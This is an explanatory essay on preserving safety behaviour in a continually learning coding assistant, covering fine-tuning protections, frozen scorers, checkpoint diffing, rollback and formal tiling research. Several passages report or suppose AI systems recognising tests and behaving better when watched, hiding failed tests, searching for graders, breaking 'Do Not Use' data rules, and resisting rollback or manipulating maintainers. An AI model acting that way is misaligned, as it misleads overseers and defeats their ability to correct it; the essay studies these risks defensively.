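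To protect refusals, CodeBot's developer would use refusing malware requests as task A. But a model that already refuses with near certainty has very small gradients on refusals, so its springs are weak. Guo and colleagues found that safety training reduced the largest Fisher values for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Harmless fine-tuning then raised the value in one part of the last layer by a factor of 11. Springs that the developer sets at release could therefore be much too weak a few updates later.

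The method is also harder to apply over a long series of updates. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) points out that the original derivation covered only two tasks and that researchers have questioned its use for more. *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) describes two extensions. One stores the old weights and importances for every task, so memory use grows with each task. The other keeps only the latest weights as the anchor, so small changes can add up, as they can when a reference policy is reset before every round. If the important weight in the example kept its importance of 99, it would move 1% of the remaining distance in each round, and after 100 rounds it would have gone 63% of the way to 1. With the original anchor, it would still be at 0.01.

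### Orthogonal gradient projection

*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) removes the part of each update that would change old answers. Moving the weights along the gradient of an output changes that output fastest. Moving them at right angles to the gradient leaves the output unchanged, as long as the step is very small. The algorithm therefore works like this:

1. Calculate the gradients of the outputs that must stay the same.
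2. Find unit vectors *u*₁, *u*₂, … at right angles to one another that span the same directions.
3. Replace each new training gradient *g* with *g* − Σ(*g* · *u*ⱼ)*u*ⱼ.
4. Update the weights with the result.

If *g* is (3, 4) and the only protected direction is (1, 0), the update uses (0, 4).

*Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes that storing the gradients takes a lot of memory. For a model with 7 billion weights, 1,000 gradients would contain 7 trillion numbers. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) adds that each protected task leaves less room for learning later ones, and that the method works poorly when the inputs of old and new tasks overlap. Requests for malware and requests for authorised security tests overlap heavily, so the update CodeBot needs may lie mostly in directions the method forbids.

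Peng and colleagues reduce the storage problem by working on one layer at a time. They record the inputs a layer receives while the model correctly refuses harmful requests, find the directions in which those inputs have almost no component, and restrict weight changes to those directions. Suppose refused requests always give the layer the input (1, 0). The method would turn a weight change of (0.3, 0.5) into (0, 0.5), which does not alter the layer's output for that input. But if training in earlier layers changed the input to (0.8, 0.6), the permitted change would alter the output by 0.3. Peng and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in the internal features that accompany refusals, and recheck those features on harmful prompts throughout training.

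They compared this combination with ordinary fine-tuning and with freezing the safety layers. The models learned to classify film reviews, classify news stories and solve mathematics problems:

| Model | Unsafe answers: ordinary | Frozen layers | Projection and penalty | Task accuracy: ordinary | Frozen layers | Projection and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5% | 24.5% | 10.8% | 85.0% | 70.3% | 85.1% |
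| Llama-3-8B | 66.0% | 20.2% | 9.8% | 87.2% | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5% | 36.8% | 24.2% | 85.8% | 73.7% | 85.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2% | 19.7% | 10.1% | 90.7% | 84.0% | 91.6% |

Freezing layers clearly reduced performance, a problem that *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) also warns about. Llama-2-7B's accuracy in mathematics, for example, was 38.3% with frozen layers and 70.8% without them. The combined method caused almost no such loss, but unsafe answers were still far too common to meet CodeBot's specification.

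Conversely, projection can also protect general skills during safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that regularly calculates gradients on small sets of helpful and truthful answers, then removes those directions from the safety updates. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse ones. Ordinary training reduced its score for following instructions from 64.3% to 51.9%, but with projection the score was 64.0%. On one test of resistance to harmful requests, the projected version scored 97.1% and the ordinary version 95.5%. A combined measure of improvement over ten tests rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, although it mixes very different tests.

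The protected directions went out of date within a single training run. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen on preference pairs alone, its accuracy on a hard test of factual knowledge fell from 3.3% to 1.6%. Recalculating the directions every five steps kept accuracy at 3.4%, but with directions fixed at the start, it fell to 1.5%. CodeBot's developer would have to reverse the roles and protect refusals from coding updates. Sun and colleagues didn't test this, but there is little reason to expect the directions for refusals to stay the same during training.

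*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains how an update that starts in a safe direction can end in a harmful one. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, both zero, and that moving *b* damages refusals by *b*². The new task's loss is −*a* − *ab*. At first, training moves only *a*, so the update looks harmless. But once *a* is positive, raising *b* also reduces the loss, so training moves *b* too. After a short time *t*, *a* is about *t* and *b* is about *t*²/2, so the damage grows as *t*⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

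Springer and colleagues prove that early damage grows at least this fast if the new task's loss curves towards the sensitive directions in this way. Removing the *b* component at every step would solve the problem in the example, but in a real network the sensitive directions rotate as the weights change, so the projection has to follow them. Their experiments on two small models supported the idea that a few directions matter most for safety, but did not test the fourth-power growth.

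### Choosing examples by gradient size

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* limits updates by filtering the training examples, and leaves every trainable weight free to change. For each batch, the method discards examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the average. It computes a gradient for each remaining example, then trains on the fifth of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median in size. Training on examples with very large gradients moved models back towards their behaviour before safety training. Such gradients often come from examples that require a terse answer where the model would normally explain itself.

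The researchers trained three models on four harmless datasets in turn: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the four stages and three runs:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
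| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Separate orthogonal directions for each task | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Medium-sized gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The filter did best on all three models, and calculating the extra gradients added 51% to the computation. Results varied widely around the averages from stage to stage, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points for the filtered Llama model. The paper's figures show that EWC made Llama slightly safer on this test, although its text describes EWC as making Llama less safe. On a broader set of attacks, EWC raised the success rate from 27.8% to 31.0%, while the filter lowered it to 5.0%.

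Guo and colleagues found much less benefit from a different filter. They chose the 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, by two measures of conflict. After training on these examples, versions of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 53% to 71% of harmful requests, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random examples. Their filter used the direction of the gradients but not their size, and their training updated every weight. The more successful filter was used with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA without filtering, Llama complied with only 2.4% of harmful requests after training on 100 examples, though this rose to 44.8% after 5,000. Filtering may therefore work best when combined with another restriction, such as LoRA.

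It also seems poorly suited to the slow erosion of CodeBot's refusals, because the examples that cause the erosion may all have medium-sized gradients and so pass the filter.

### Recalibration and separate components

A developer can respond to a changing representation by recalibrating the scorer. They keep a set of labelled requests, run them through each new version of CodeBot and refit the scorer to the new vectors. Lee and colleagues tried a simpler version that reset only the threshold and used only harmless requests. Accuracy then ranged from 45% to 97%, so this version isn't dependable. *ASCENT* (2026) applies the same idea to protected directions by recalculating them periodically during fine-tuning.

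*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the internal direction associated with refusals drifts most sharply early in training, so a developer should recalibrate more often then. A mild penalty on this drift reduced safety risks without hurting performance on the new task, while a strong one reduced them further but lowered performance somewhat.

Recalibration makes the labelled examples the anchor instead of the scorer, so people should choose the labels and protect them from later changes. If the current CodeBot supplied the labels, any drift in its judgment would pass into the scorer.

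Freezing the encoder as well avoids the need to recalibrate. The scorer gets its own permanent copy of January's encoder and takes CodeBot's text as input, so the same text always produces the same vector and the same score. This seems the better choice for CodeBot, although it means running a second model. But January's encoder was trained before the library came out in March, so the scorer may give the wrong score to malware that uses the library. CodeBot can also still find other text that the scorer rates wrongly.

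The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring this kind of separation in the system's architecture, with stable components for safety behaviours and plastic ones that learn from use. The separation protects users only if the stable component controls which actions are carried out. If the scorer only advised CodeBot, CodeBot could learn to ignore it even though the scorer itself never changed. Ordinary software should therefore block any action the scorer hasn't approved, and the developer could prove that no action bypasses this check, much as it could for the installer.

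A less demanding option is to let refusals weaken and then repair them. Guo and colleagues used ten safety examples to reduce compliance with harmful requests to zero after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 safety examples to do the same after fine-tuning on 5,000. *NeST* (2026) trains only the safety neurons and records them, so that a developer can strengthen later versions of the same base model. Developers could make repairs like these after every CodeBot update, but the repairs would restore only the behaviours that someone thought to include.

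### Corrections that a frozen module cannot learn

Freezing a module preserves its mistakes along with its values. If the developer decides in June to serve verified security teams, the scorer frozen in January will still give attack code a low rating, so training will keep pushing CodeBot to refuse these customers even after they prove their identity. Similarly, if the original labels wrongly treated every discussion of software vulnerabilities as dangerous, further experience would not correct the scorer.

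People can replace the module, and a stored file won't resist them as a realistic agent might resist a change to its utility function. But each replacement gives up the old guarantee and depends on new labels. So it makes sense to freeze a narrow scorer that covers only refusals, honest reporting and stopping when told to, and to let CodeBot's working habits change freely. Before replacing the scorer, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same cases and have people review every case where the two disagree. In June, those cases should all involve verified security teams.

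## Comparing checkpoints and rolling back

A penalty or a frozen scorer can slow drift, but neither shows whether CodeBot has drifted anyway. To find out, the developer has to compare the current CodeBot with a saved copy. The developer also has to be ready to restore that copy if CodeBot has drifted.

### Why an evaluation expires

An evaluation of a frozen model stays valid until the next release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that an evaluation of a system that learns in use has a half-life. If CodeBot spends the spring helping security researchers, a January report that it is poor at writing exploits may be wrong by June, even if it still refuses the same requests.

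The order of training makes this worse. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that safety training currently has a "last-mover advantage", which it loses once the model keeps learning from users' data after release.

*What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote talk, warns that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static model. Monitors are one example. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and was calibrated on the release version. The monitor may raise alarms about requests the system has since learned to handle, and miss failures that didn't exist at release.

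The developer could test CodeBot after every update, but if the test conversations enter its training data, CodeBot may learn to pass the tests rather than to be safe. Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider constant testing infeasible when each customer's copy learns separately, because 10,000 customers would soon have 10,000 different CodeBots. The developer would have to test a random sample instead.

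### From checkpoint to decision

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. **Save.** The developer pauses learning and stores the weights, notes, standing instructions and list of tools together, with a log of the data used since the previous checkpoint.
2. **Test.** A copy with learning switched off takes a fixed battery of behavioural tests. The release version takes the same tests, and the transcripts stay out of all training data.
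3. **Look inside.** Engineers compare the internal activity of the two versions on the same text.
4. **Check the alarms.** They compare each result with a level chosen before the test.
5. **Decide.** They accept the checkpoint, retrain it, or restore an earlier one.

Unlike an update gate, this procedure also covers whatever has built up since the last update, including CodeBot's newest notes.

An alarm starts an investigation, so it can go off by mistake more often than a gate with an error budget could, but it still can't go off every day. CodeBot is updated every five hours, which gives 1,752 checkpoints a year. If an alarm went off whenever a score rose by two standard errors, chance alone would cause about 40 false alarms a year for each behaviour. Raising the threshold to three standard errors would reduce that to two or three.

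### What a behavioural battery can rule out

Suppose CodeBot passes 3,000 tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If CodeBot handled a million similar requests a day, it could still fail up to about 1,000 times daily.

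Rarer failures quickly become impractical to find. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests has only a 3% chance of appearing in 3,000 tests, and the developer would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it.

The bound also covers only requests drawn in the same way as the tests. If all 3,000 tests were single questions in English, the bound doesn't cover the fortieth turn of a conversation in Portuguese, or CodeBot's behavior after it has read a particular customer's notes, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't change that.

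### Comparing the internals

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests checking whether the mechanisms behind a behaviour have survived, but says that the tools to do this don't yet exist. If engineers knew which 50 internal features produce refusals, they could check them after every batch of updates, and might see them weaken before CodeBot failed any test. The check could still miss a lost behaviour, because a feature can survive after the behaviour that depended on it has gone, as apparently happened in Guo and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama.

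Model diffing compares two models' internal representations to find out what changed. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), its advantage over behavioural tests is that nobody has to know in advance what to look for.

A common tool for this is the crosscoder, a small network that learns one dictionary of features for both models. Engineers give the two models the same text and record their activity at one layer. The crosscoder converts each record into a score for every feature, averages the two sets of scores, keeps only the highest few, and tries to rebuild both records from them. Each feature *i* has one vector for rebuilding the old model's activity, *d*ᵢ(old), and another for the new model's, *d*ᵢ(new). The ratio

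*R*ᵢ = |*d*ᵢ(old)| / (|*d*ᵢ(old)| + |*d*ᵢ(new)|)

shows where the feature belongs. It is near 0.5 for a shared feature and near 1 for one found only in the old model. If the two lengths are 0.2 and 1.8, *R* is 0.1, so the feature is mostly new.

Standard crosscoders tend to miss small, specific changes because they learn to rebuild activity accurately on average, and a feature that matters in one conversation out of thousands hardly affects that average. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) added a second objective, predicting the difference between the two models using only features that aren't reserved for what the models share. They also fed both models text that one or the other had written, since a change is most likely to show in the changed model's own answers.

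They tried this on ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each with a planted change such as a false belief, a secret word or emergent misalignment. In every setting, they found features that altered the planted behaviour when strengthened or weakened. One misaligned model had a feature for a toxic persona, which responded to sexualised role-play and manipulative persuasion. Another model had acquired a preference from training on apparently meaningless numbers, and its features responded to cats and to strings of digits. Leaving out the original fine-tuning data made no qualitative difference, which is useful for a developer who can't tell which of a billion tokens caused a change.

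This is good evidence that diffing can find a narrow change, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) makes the same claim in its title. The evidence is weaker that diffing would find a change nobody had planted, because Kassem and colleagues knew what each model had learned and could recognise the right feature. Narrow training also tends to concentrate its effects in one or two features, whereas a month of CodeBot's updates would mix thousands of tasks. Each comparison used about 200 million tokens, and someone then has to interpret the features, so a weekly comparison seems more realistic than one every five hours.

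During training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better and better in scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that diffing also showed a feature for "fake or suspicious content" becoming more active in those scenarios. When researchers suppressed this feature, the model misbehaved more often. In one test it trained a system on data marked "Do Not Use", while stating that this broke the rules. Some of the apparent improvement therefore probably came from recognising the scenarios as artificial, which scores for good and bad conduct alone would not have revealed.

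### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks a character trait. To build one for flattery, engineers have the model answer the same questions once in a flattering way and once plainly. They average the activity at one layer over each set of answers and subtract the plain average from the flattering one to get a vector *v*. At each checkpoint they then measure

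shift = (*h*_new − *h*_old) · *v* / |*v*|,

where *h* is the average activity on a fixed set of ordinary questions.

Suppose *v* is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the average activity moves by (0.6, 0.8), the shift along *v* is 1, or a fifth of the distance from plain answers to flattering ones. If it moves by (0.8, −0.6), it moves just as far, but the shift along *v* is zero. So a persona vector can separate a change in one trait from the general movement that all learning causes.

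The vector also takes much less compute than a crosscoder. But like a behavioural battery, it covers only traits that someone has thought of. It can also go out of date, like the frozen scorer that read CodeBot's internal activity, because the model may represent flattery in a different direction after later training. The developer should rebuild the vector from time to time. If the new direction differs from the old one, the developer should investigate.

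### The Goal Drift Index

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, combined several such checks in one system. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model, 189 tasks, split equally among programming, mathematics and tests of whether it would repeat common falsehoods. The model answered each task, received feedback in a new prompt and tried again, for up to 20 cycles. It revised its answers without any training of its weights, so these cycles resemble CodeBot's use of notes more than its weight updates.

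After each cycle, the Goal Drift Index compared the new response with the first one. The index is a weighted sum of four measures, each scaled so that zero means no change. Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights to a small set of responses in which people had marked substantial drift, and set the alarm threshold at 0.44. The last two columns of this table apply the index to two invented changes in CodeBot. In the first, CodeBot replaces a one-line refusal with a longer one that gives reasons and lists safe alternatives. In the second, it deletes the line that checks the user's password in a long program.

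| Measure | Weight | Longer refusal | Deleted password check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, from the angle between vectors that represent the responses | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Vocabulary | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Format, such as length and use of lists | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Spread of recent responses | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| **Goal Drift Index** | | **0.46** | **0.03** |

The index measures change in output, which can occur while the goal stays the same, and a goal can also change without changing the output. This is why the harmless change triggers the alarm while the dangerous one doesn't come close to triggering it.

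Two other checks run alongside it. The constraint check records the share of explicit rules that a response satisfies, such as being valid Python or containing no fabricated facts, and the run stops if a response satisfies none. The regression check fits a trend to the quality scores so far and estimates the chance that the next score will fall well below the best one. For example, if the best score is 0.80 and a meaningful fall is 0.05, the check estimates the chance of a score below 0.75. That chance is about 16% if the trend predicts 0.78 and scores typically vary by 0.03.

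Quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in programming, from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics and from 0.678 to 0.704 in truthfulness. The average index was between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three, well below its alarm level. The model broke no rules in programming or mathematics, but it broke them 170 times in truthfulness, including 91 fabrications. The constraint check detected those violations, and it is much closer to the tests in CodeBot's specification than the index is.

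Sahoo and colleagues argue that unmonitored improvement would probably have drifted more, but they didn't run that comparison, so their results can't show that the safeguards prevented anything. Some of their figures also conflict. They report both that 27.5% of the tasks settled within 20 cycles and that 91.5% did. Even so, their advice to save a checkpoint at every cycle and have people review the records every 10 to 20 cycles is sensible. For CodeBot, that would mean a review every two to four days.

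### Evaluating trajectories

Checkpoint comparisons show how CodeBot has already changed, but Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study how it could change, by testing whole paths of learning before release. Copies of the system would spend a long time in a sandbox, a controlled environment with simulated users. Some copies would get inputs chosen by evaluators, some would interact with users who respond to their actions, and some would choose their own next task. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch learning off, test each copy and record how its abilities and tendencies had changed.

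The developer could then use these records to train a monitor that predicts the system's later behaviour, with a stated uncertainty, from its current state and the experiences it is about to have. If the monitor predicted that the refusals of one customer's CodeBot would weaken next month, the developer could intervene before then.

Both the number of paths and their length matter. If 20 simulated copies of CodeBot each ran for six months and all stayed within tolerance, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of such paths leave tolerance, however many tests each copy took. Short paths can also miss a sudden change. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent would have shown no failures in a 40-round sandbox, but it collapsed later.

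Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that forecasting may also fail because the system is chaotic. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences grow exponentially. Suppose two copies of CodeBot differ by 0.01 percentage points in how often they comply with harmful requests, and the gap doubles every week. After ten weeks it would be about 10 points. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by little more than three weeks.

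A learning system may also have several attractors, stable patterns of behaviour that it settles into from different starting points. Every copy in the sandbox might settle into a safe attractor, while an unusual customer's requests push a deployed copy into another. Users could then keep it there by rewarding that behaviour. One pair of diverging copies would demonstrate chaos, and one bad outcome would reveal another attractor, but no number of well-behaved paths can rule out either possibility.

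Nobody knows how far this applies to language models. The argument rests mostly on analogies with other complex systems, and Pacchiardi and colleagues treat it as a question for experiments on systems already in use. They also suggest designs that would make prediction easier. An update rule could be contractive, so that differences between copies shrink with each update. A circuit-breaker could pause or partly undo learning when the monitor's forecasts become unreliable.

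### When the model recognises the test

The most serious objection to all these comparisons is that models increasingly recognise tests. Even without any intent to deceive, CodeBot might learn that formal, systematic questions about malware usually come from evaluators, and be more careful with evaluators than with ordinary users.

Such a change can make a worsening model look better. Suppose CodeBot never hides a failed test when it suspects an evaluation, but hides one in 2% of the tasks it believes are real. In January it recognises 20% of the test battery's tasks as evaluations, so the measured rate is 1.6% (2% of the other 80%). By September it recognises 80% of them, and its rate in tasks it believes are real has tripled to 6%, but the measured rate has still fallen to 1.2% (6% of the other 20%).

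Models' recognition of tests has grown quickly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) puts it at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. Some models searched for the grading program during a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) notes that in 43% of automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge connected internal signs of test awareness with a concrete choice by the model, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic didn't report whether test awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026), a government institute's account of its pre-release tests, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

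Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, but this has so far affected their behaviour less than the growth in recognition might suggest. Anthropic examined 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that features linked to test awareness only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned. The finished model still behaved at least about as well as its predecessors when Anthropic suppressed those features. Awareness of a test may simply remind a model of its principles. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on behaviour.

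So a battery is still worth running, but the developer should also measure, at every checkpoint, how often CodeBot recognizes that it is being tested. If failures drop while recognition rises, the drop isn't evidence of improvement. Engineers can also build test items from real coding sessions, suppress the recognition features and repeat the battery, and have people review a random sample of CodeBot's actual work, with customers' permission. The review gives CodeBot the fewest cues that it is being tested, because the work it samples wasn't done as a test.

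### Drift below every alarm

Comparing each checkpoint only with the one before it would miss slow drift, and even comparing it with the release version can take a long time to reveal the drift. Suppose CodeBot's compliance with harmful requests starts at 2% and rises by 0.02 points with each update. After 50 updates, or about ten days, it has risen by one point. A battery of 1,000 requests with its alarm set at three standard errors, or about 1.9 points, would probably not trigger the alarm.

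Combining the results from those 50 checkpoints reveals the trend. CodeBot has answered 50,000 requests across them, and its average compliance is about half a point above the release rate. If the release version has also answered 50,000 requests, the difference is more than five times its standard error. The developer would find the drift at half the specification's tolerance, without running a larger battery at any single checkpoint.

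Comparing a checkpoint with the previous one still helps engineers find the cause of a change. If a behaviour changed during the year and stayed changed, they can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. They can search all 1,752 checkpoints in eleven rounds. Gradual drift has no single cause to find this way, but engineers may be able to tell from the logs which kind of training example kept pushing the behaviour in the same direction.

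After a change is approved, the affected behaviour needs a new baseline, recorded in the same way as a reset of the reference policy. The January version should remain the baseline for all other behaviour.

### What rollback discards

Rollback restores every behaviour of the saved version, including those nobody tested, which repair by retraining can't guarantee. But it also removes everything the system has learned since. If the 60th of 100 updates did the damage, going back to the 59th checkpoint loses 41 updates, or eight and a half days of learning. If the drift was slow, the last clean version may be January's, saved before the system learned the March library and received the June correction.

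The developer could replay the logged training data without the harmful part. But the drifted CodeBot produced much of that data, and Cursor's method depends on data from the current version of the model. Restoring the weights also doesn't remove the cause of the drift. If users' reactions still reward compliance, the restored CodeBot will drift the same way again, so the developer must also change the reward or the data before learning resumes, as Cursor did with Composer.

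Some effects lie outside the checkpoint altogether. Rollback can't recall insecure code that customers have already installed. It can't undo a deleted database either.

Storage limits how far back a developer can roll a model. A model with 480 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 960 gigabytes, so a year of checkpoints would fill about 1.7 petabytes. Keeping every checkpoint for a month and one a week after that would cut this by nearly 90%, but leave fewer older versions to choose from. The developer should keep the January release permanently.

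Formal research on self-modification mostly didn't rely on rollback. A Gödel machine needs its proof before a rewrite because the rewrite may replace everything, including anything that could have reversed it. An agent like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would have a reason to prevent a rollback once its goals changed, since it would judge the old version by its new goals. CodeBot's developer should therefore keep the restore command, like the tests and the log, where CodeBot can't alter it.

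Text memory allows much finer rollback. Engineers can list the notes that have changed since January, delete one and keep the rest. If they can't tell which note caused the harm, they can remove half of the changed notes, rerun the test battery and narrow the search, although this fails if the harm comes from several notes in combination.

A reviewer can read a note without recognizing the effect it will have. For example, a reviewer might have approved all the programming lessons that weakened refusals in Shao and colleagues' coding agent. Deleting a bad note later may not be enough, because CodeBot may have already copied its instruction into newer notes, or the developer may have trained the weights on sessions in which CodeBot followed it. Each note should therefore record which session and earlier notes it came from, and the training log should record which notes were in use, so that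 the developer can trace what else to remove.

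## Deciding whether to return to the formal research

The tests, penalties, frozen scorers and saved checkpoints that might protect CodeBot come mostly from engineering and statistics. Someone deciding what to work on for a year, or what to fund, may wonder whether the older mathematics is worth the time or money.

### Why researchers left

MIRI did much of the formal work, and its strategy updates show how that work lost priority. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) explained that the research was meant to achieve "deconfusion", or learning to think about subjects such as goals and optimisation without talking nonsense. MIRI never expected it to lead directly to a design for a safe AI. The older research continued alongside a newer programme that built software and looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains current networks. But Soares thought haste was essential,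 and good engineers could speed up the newer programme, whereas only an unusual kind of mathematician could speed up the older research.

MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes Soares as saying that the newer programme had "largely failed". He was not judging tiling. Soares didn't know whether to blame poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He and his colleagues gave up partly because they were moving too slowly for the deadline they expected.

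Four years later, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* put policy and public communication ahead of research. That June, MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, which did the formal work on these problems, would leave to work independently. The leaders who had sponsored the team had grown pessimistic about getting significant results "within the relevant timeframes", but they didn't claim that the mathematics was wrong or that the problem had gone away.

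Some people close to MIRI disagreed. In a footnote to the 2024 strategy, one staff member argued that research was MIRI's real advantage, and that its experience with agent foundations could produce theoretical frameworks for regulators. A commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) asked why an organisation that wanted a pause in AI development would stop sponsoring the research that a pause was supposed to make time for. Soares guessed in 2018 that most outsiders saw no practical interest even in the programme that produced software, which gave them a simpler reason to stay away.

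### What the field gave up

The largest loss was a criterion meant to hold for any number of updates. If each CodeBot update has a 99.9% chance of leaving its goals intact, the chance that all 1,752 updates in a year do so is only about 17%. A tiling argument is meant to avoid this compounding risk. If a version with some property has no motive to remove it, its successor will have the property too, and the same reasoning applies to the successor. An error budget like that of the Statistical Gödel Machine also covers an unlimited series of updates, but it applies to test scores, not the reasons behind them.

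The formal work also considered what the agent itself would want. A safeguard that CodeBot would remove if it could lasts only until CodeBot gets the chance. Demski and colleagues include indirect ways of removing it, such as manipulating the people who maintain it. In a project description for MATS, a mentoring programme for safety researchers, Demski adds that intelligent agents can break otherwise reliable empirical patterns, often deliberately. A falling failure rate on CodeBot's tests is one such pattern, because a system that recognises tests can lower its failure rate without improving.

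Finally, proving a theorem requires stating its assumptions, so critics know what to attack. Demski and colleagues point out that a desirable property rarely tiles alone, because every property used in the argument has to persist too. For example, CodeBot's honest reporting depends on its reading test results correctly. A developer who protects only the final report's honesty might not notice when CodeBot stops opening the results file. Writing out an argument for why the honesty will last would reveal that it depends on CodeBot reading the results.

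### What nobody had achieved

The formal research never produced a safeguard that a company could have used. No tiling theorem covered a trained network, and no one had described an agent that reliably kept its goals while accepting authorised corrections to them. Demski and colleagues call their own results mathematical sketches and say that tiling theorems have "a long way to go" before they offer significant practical advice.

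Even the first version of the tiling problem seems to have no published solution. Soares reported in 2018 that he had stumbled on one, and promised a paper "eventually". In 2025 Demski and colleagues still described Löb's theorem as a significant obstacle for agents that reason logically.

Another line of work, on reflective oracles, gave agents a consistent way to hold probabilistic beliefs about agents like themselves. But it relied on an imaginary computation that can predict the output of any computation, including itself. An agent with that power can foresee everything its successor will do, so this approach doesn't satisfy the Vingean principle.

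So no deployed system lost protection when MIRI's team left. A funder who revived the work would be paying for a chance of better protection later.

### The case for revival

The old question of whether a model can trust later versions of itself has become practical with continual learning. It was hypothetical while developers froze models at release, because those models had no later versions. Some researchers who study continual learning in language-model agents now recommend theoretical work on the stability of values, building on earlier work on tiling, Vingean reflection and logical induction.

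Supporters can also argue that stability is a separate problem from alignment at release. A developer could align CodeBot correctly in January and still see it become misaligned later, because learning changes how a system interprets its goals. Suppose CodeBot aims to protect customers' private data, which in January it takes to mean passwords and payment records. By September it has learned that error logs and typing habits can also identify people, so it starts deleting logs that the customers need, even though it would still describe its goal in the same words.

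Goals are harder to keep stable when a system has several, because reasoning about conflicts between them may lead it to serve only one. People mostly keep their important values as their beliefs change, which is somewhat reassuring. But they do so for only a few decades, they have little power to edit their own minds, and other people's reactions help correct them when they drift.

The work is also badly neglected. After the team left MIRI, Demski knew of nobody else from the earlier tiling research who was still pursuing it, so adding one or two capable researchers would noticeably enlarge the field. It also means that nobody has tried the obvious next steps many times over, though this doesn't make success likely.

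A developer might avoid much of the problem by building a system that follows current instructions instead of pursuing values of its own. People could then notice an unwelcome change and order a correction. Only one disposition, following instructions, would have to stay stable. However, this design also gives a great deal of power to whoever issues the instructions.

### Redirecting it towards learning systems

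Demski still studies trust between agents but has changed the model. According to a later project description for MATS, perfecting decision theory now matters less than getting closer to what happens in frontier laboratories. The new model has two learning reasoners, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing progress by AI. Demski asks when the first should trust the second.

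Both are logical inductors. A logical inductor gives probabilities to mathematical statements that it hasn't had time to prove or refute. It works like a betting market in which each statement has a price between $0 and $1. Programs trade on the patterns they detect, and the prices adjust so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if nobody can compute a certain very distant digit of π, the price of "this digit is 7" should settle near 10 cents. A logical inductor keeps learning and has limited computing power, so it resembles CodeBot more than a perfect optimiser does.

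A simple way to express trust, though not necessarily the one Demski will choose, is

E_H[*X* | the AI's estimate of *X* is *p*] = *p*,

where E_H is the human reasoner's expectation and *X* is 1 if an update is safe and 0 if it isn't. Suppose CodeBot's developer gives an update a 60% chance of being safe and CodeBot puts it at 90%. If the condition holds, the developer should move to 90%. It might well hold for questions about library versions, where CodeBot has a long record, and fail for questions about CodeBot's own notes. A useful theorem would tell the developer what evidence from the first kind of question could justify trust on the second. Any company that asks an AI system to review its own successor already faces this problem.

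The weakness is that logical induction's guarantees concern the long run. Demski has warned against studying only what a learning system eventually converges to, because interesting systems take too long to get there. In the other MATS description, Demski therefore mentions a more speculative project, in which researchers would guess what advice would follow from a finished theory and turn those guesses into experiments for present-day machine learning. A funder would see results from this project sooner, but a good result wouldn't show that the theory behind the guess was right.

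### Objections to returning

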